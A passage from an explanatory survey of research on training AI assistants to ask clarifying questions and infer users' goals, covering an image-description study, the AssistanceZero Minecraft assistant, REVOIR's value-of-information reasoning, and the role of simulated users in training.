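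Later work by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trains this skill in an assistant, Qwen3-8B. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide up to 15 of its details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about. The assistant asks questions and then writes its own full description. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers, so a question increases the reward only if the assistant uses the answer in its description.

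When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to make better guesses. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs with the trained and untrained assistants, for a total of 456 rounds. They could stop answering whenever they liked.

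| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words read and written in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so the number of questions is a poor measure of effort. Pranav M R and colleagues did not measure how tiring people found the exchange.

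### Building a house without seeing the plan

In a full assistance game, an assistant can learn the person's goal by asking questions and also by watching the person work, while helping at the same time. *AssistanceZero*, which uses a Minecraft building task, appears to be the largest attempt to solve such a game directly. The person sees the plan of a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and -1 for each wrong one.

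Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so an assistant could keep a probability for each. This is impossible when the goal is one of more than 10^400 houses. The *AssistanceZero* network instead predicts which of ten block types belongs at each position, which takes about 11,000 numbers. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future payoff.

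The assistant uses these predictions to plan by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which the game-playing program AlphaZero used for chess and Go. Each simulated line of play goes as follows:

1. Choose an assistant action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a likely human action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the resulting blocks, and estimate the payoff by averaging over the predicted goals.
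4. Repeat until the search reaches a situation it hasn't seen, estimate the future payoff from there, and use it to update the value of the earlier actions.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the person's real actions, the payoffs and the true plan, which the training algorithm is given.

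Averaging over goals makes it easier to learn when to act. If the assistant is 70% sure that a stone block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so the assistant should wait for more evidence. PPO learns only from the actual result, so a good decision that turns out badly looks like a mistake.

With a simulated person, the assistant trained by this method built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant. Together, the person and the assistant completed 79.8% of the house, while the person alone completed 70.8%. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to perform as well without it. A version without memory of earlier steps didn't help at all, as one would expect if the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person has done.

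The simulated person had to be realistic, so the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models of human behaviour with the recordings. In three minutes, real people built 25% of a house. Models that only maximised reward built about 80%, and models that only imitated people built 8% to 10%. A model that combined imitation and planning built about 26%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant for the human study.

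In that study, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions. They rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| An expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove similar ones. The weak result for the imitation assistant is less informative, since it learned from only nine sessions with a human helper. The comparison did not include an RLHF assistant because a single step, such as moving left, is hard for a rater to judge.

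### From blocks to conversations

*AssistanceZero* also proposes a way to train language models in an assistance game. Chat messages would be the actions, and a large set of written task descriptions would supply the goals. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user doesn't see. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs that the user never noticed, whereas a rater can only reward what they notice.

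The training by Pranav M R and colleagues closely resembles this proposal, but it covers only questions about images. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game without any training. Its assistant, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses at what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much asking would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the effort of reading and answering the question, the same calculation as for the report that needed shortening.

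In a test with simulated households, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked, although it had examples of other users' preferences.

REVOIR can also account for the possibility that a user may correct a wrong answer, in which case acting first is sometimes an easier way to find out what they want. In a question-answering test with a small Llama model, it was the only method for which allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Increasing the amount of general reasoning did not have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification when its reasoning effort was above low, apparently because it used the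 extra reasoning to work on its answer.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead. In the household test it also had to ask all its questions before it started work, so, unlike the Minecraft assistant, it couldn't learn by helping. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not tested it with real users.

### Interruptions and vague wishes

People may prefer an assistant that interrupts them less, even if each interruption could be useful. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to increase the user's influence over the outcome. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Their assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. Like questions, suggestions take the user's attention. The content of the suggestions also changed, so the study doesn't show how much of the preference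 came from having fewer of them.

In the question-answering test, REVOIR's formula applies no penalty to messages up to a set number of words, and beyond that the penalty rises with length. The formula leaves out timing, although a short question in the middle of a difficult task can be more disruptive than a long one at the start.

A question also helps little if the user doesn't know the answer. In the image study, people could look at the photograph whenever they liked, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real wishes are often vaguer and can change. Someone who wants a friendlier tone in a letter may not know what that means until they see a draft. Comparisons help with this, but UserAlign treats every choice as final, which is risky if the user is still deciding.

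*Not Every User Says It All (2026)* points out that the people who describe their needs least completely often have the least technical experience. They have the most to gain from good questions, but an assistant that expects precise answers could serve them worst.

### Training with a simulated user

Nearly all of this training uses a language model in place of the user, because real conversations are slow and expensive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of simulator matters by training the same assistant with each of two simulated users. One is an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, and the other is trained on messages that real people sent to chatbots.

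In one study, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of the time. On a benchmark of real requests, using a larger version of the realistic user model improved results significantly, but using a larger role-playing model did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant never learns to deal with people who are unclear or change direction.

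CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing user, yet people preferred the resulting model. It isn't clear why the two results differed, because the experiments used different models and rewards. One reason may be that CollabLLM's reward compared the outcome with a known target, while Suh and colleagues relied on judge models' scores for the conversation. The image assistant also worked with real people, and its simulated user only had to answer questions about a fixed description.

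A simulated user has to give answers that fit its goal. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify (2026)*, the assistant learned to ask about 87% of ambiguous requests when GPT-4o played the user during training, 86% when a seven-billion-parameter model did, and 46% when a three-billion-parameter model did. The smallest model's wrong answers probably made good questions look useless.
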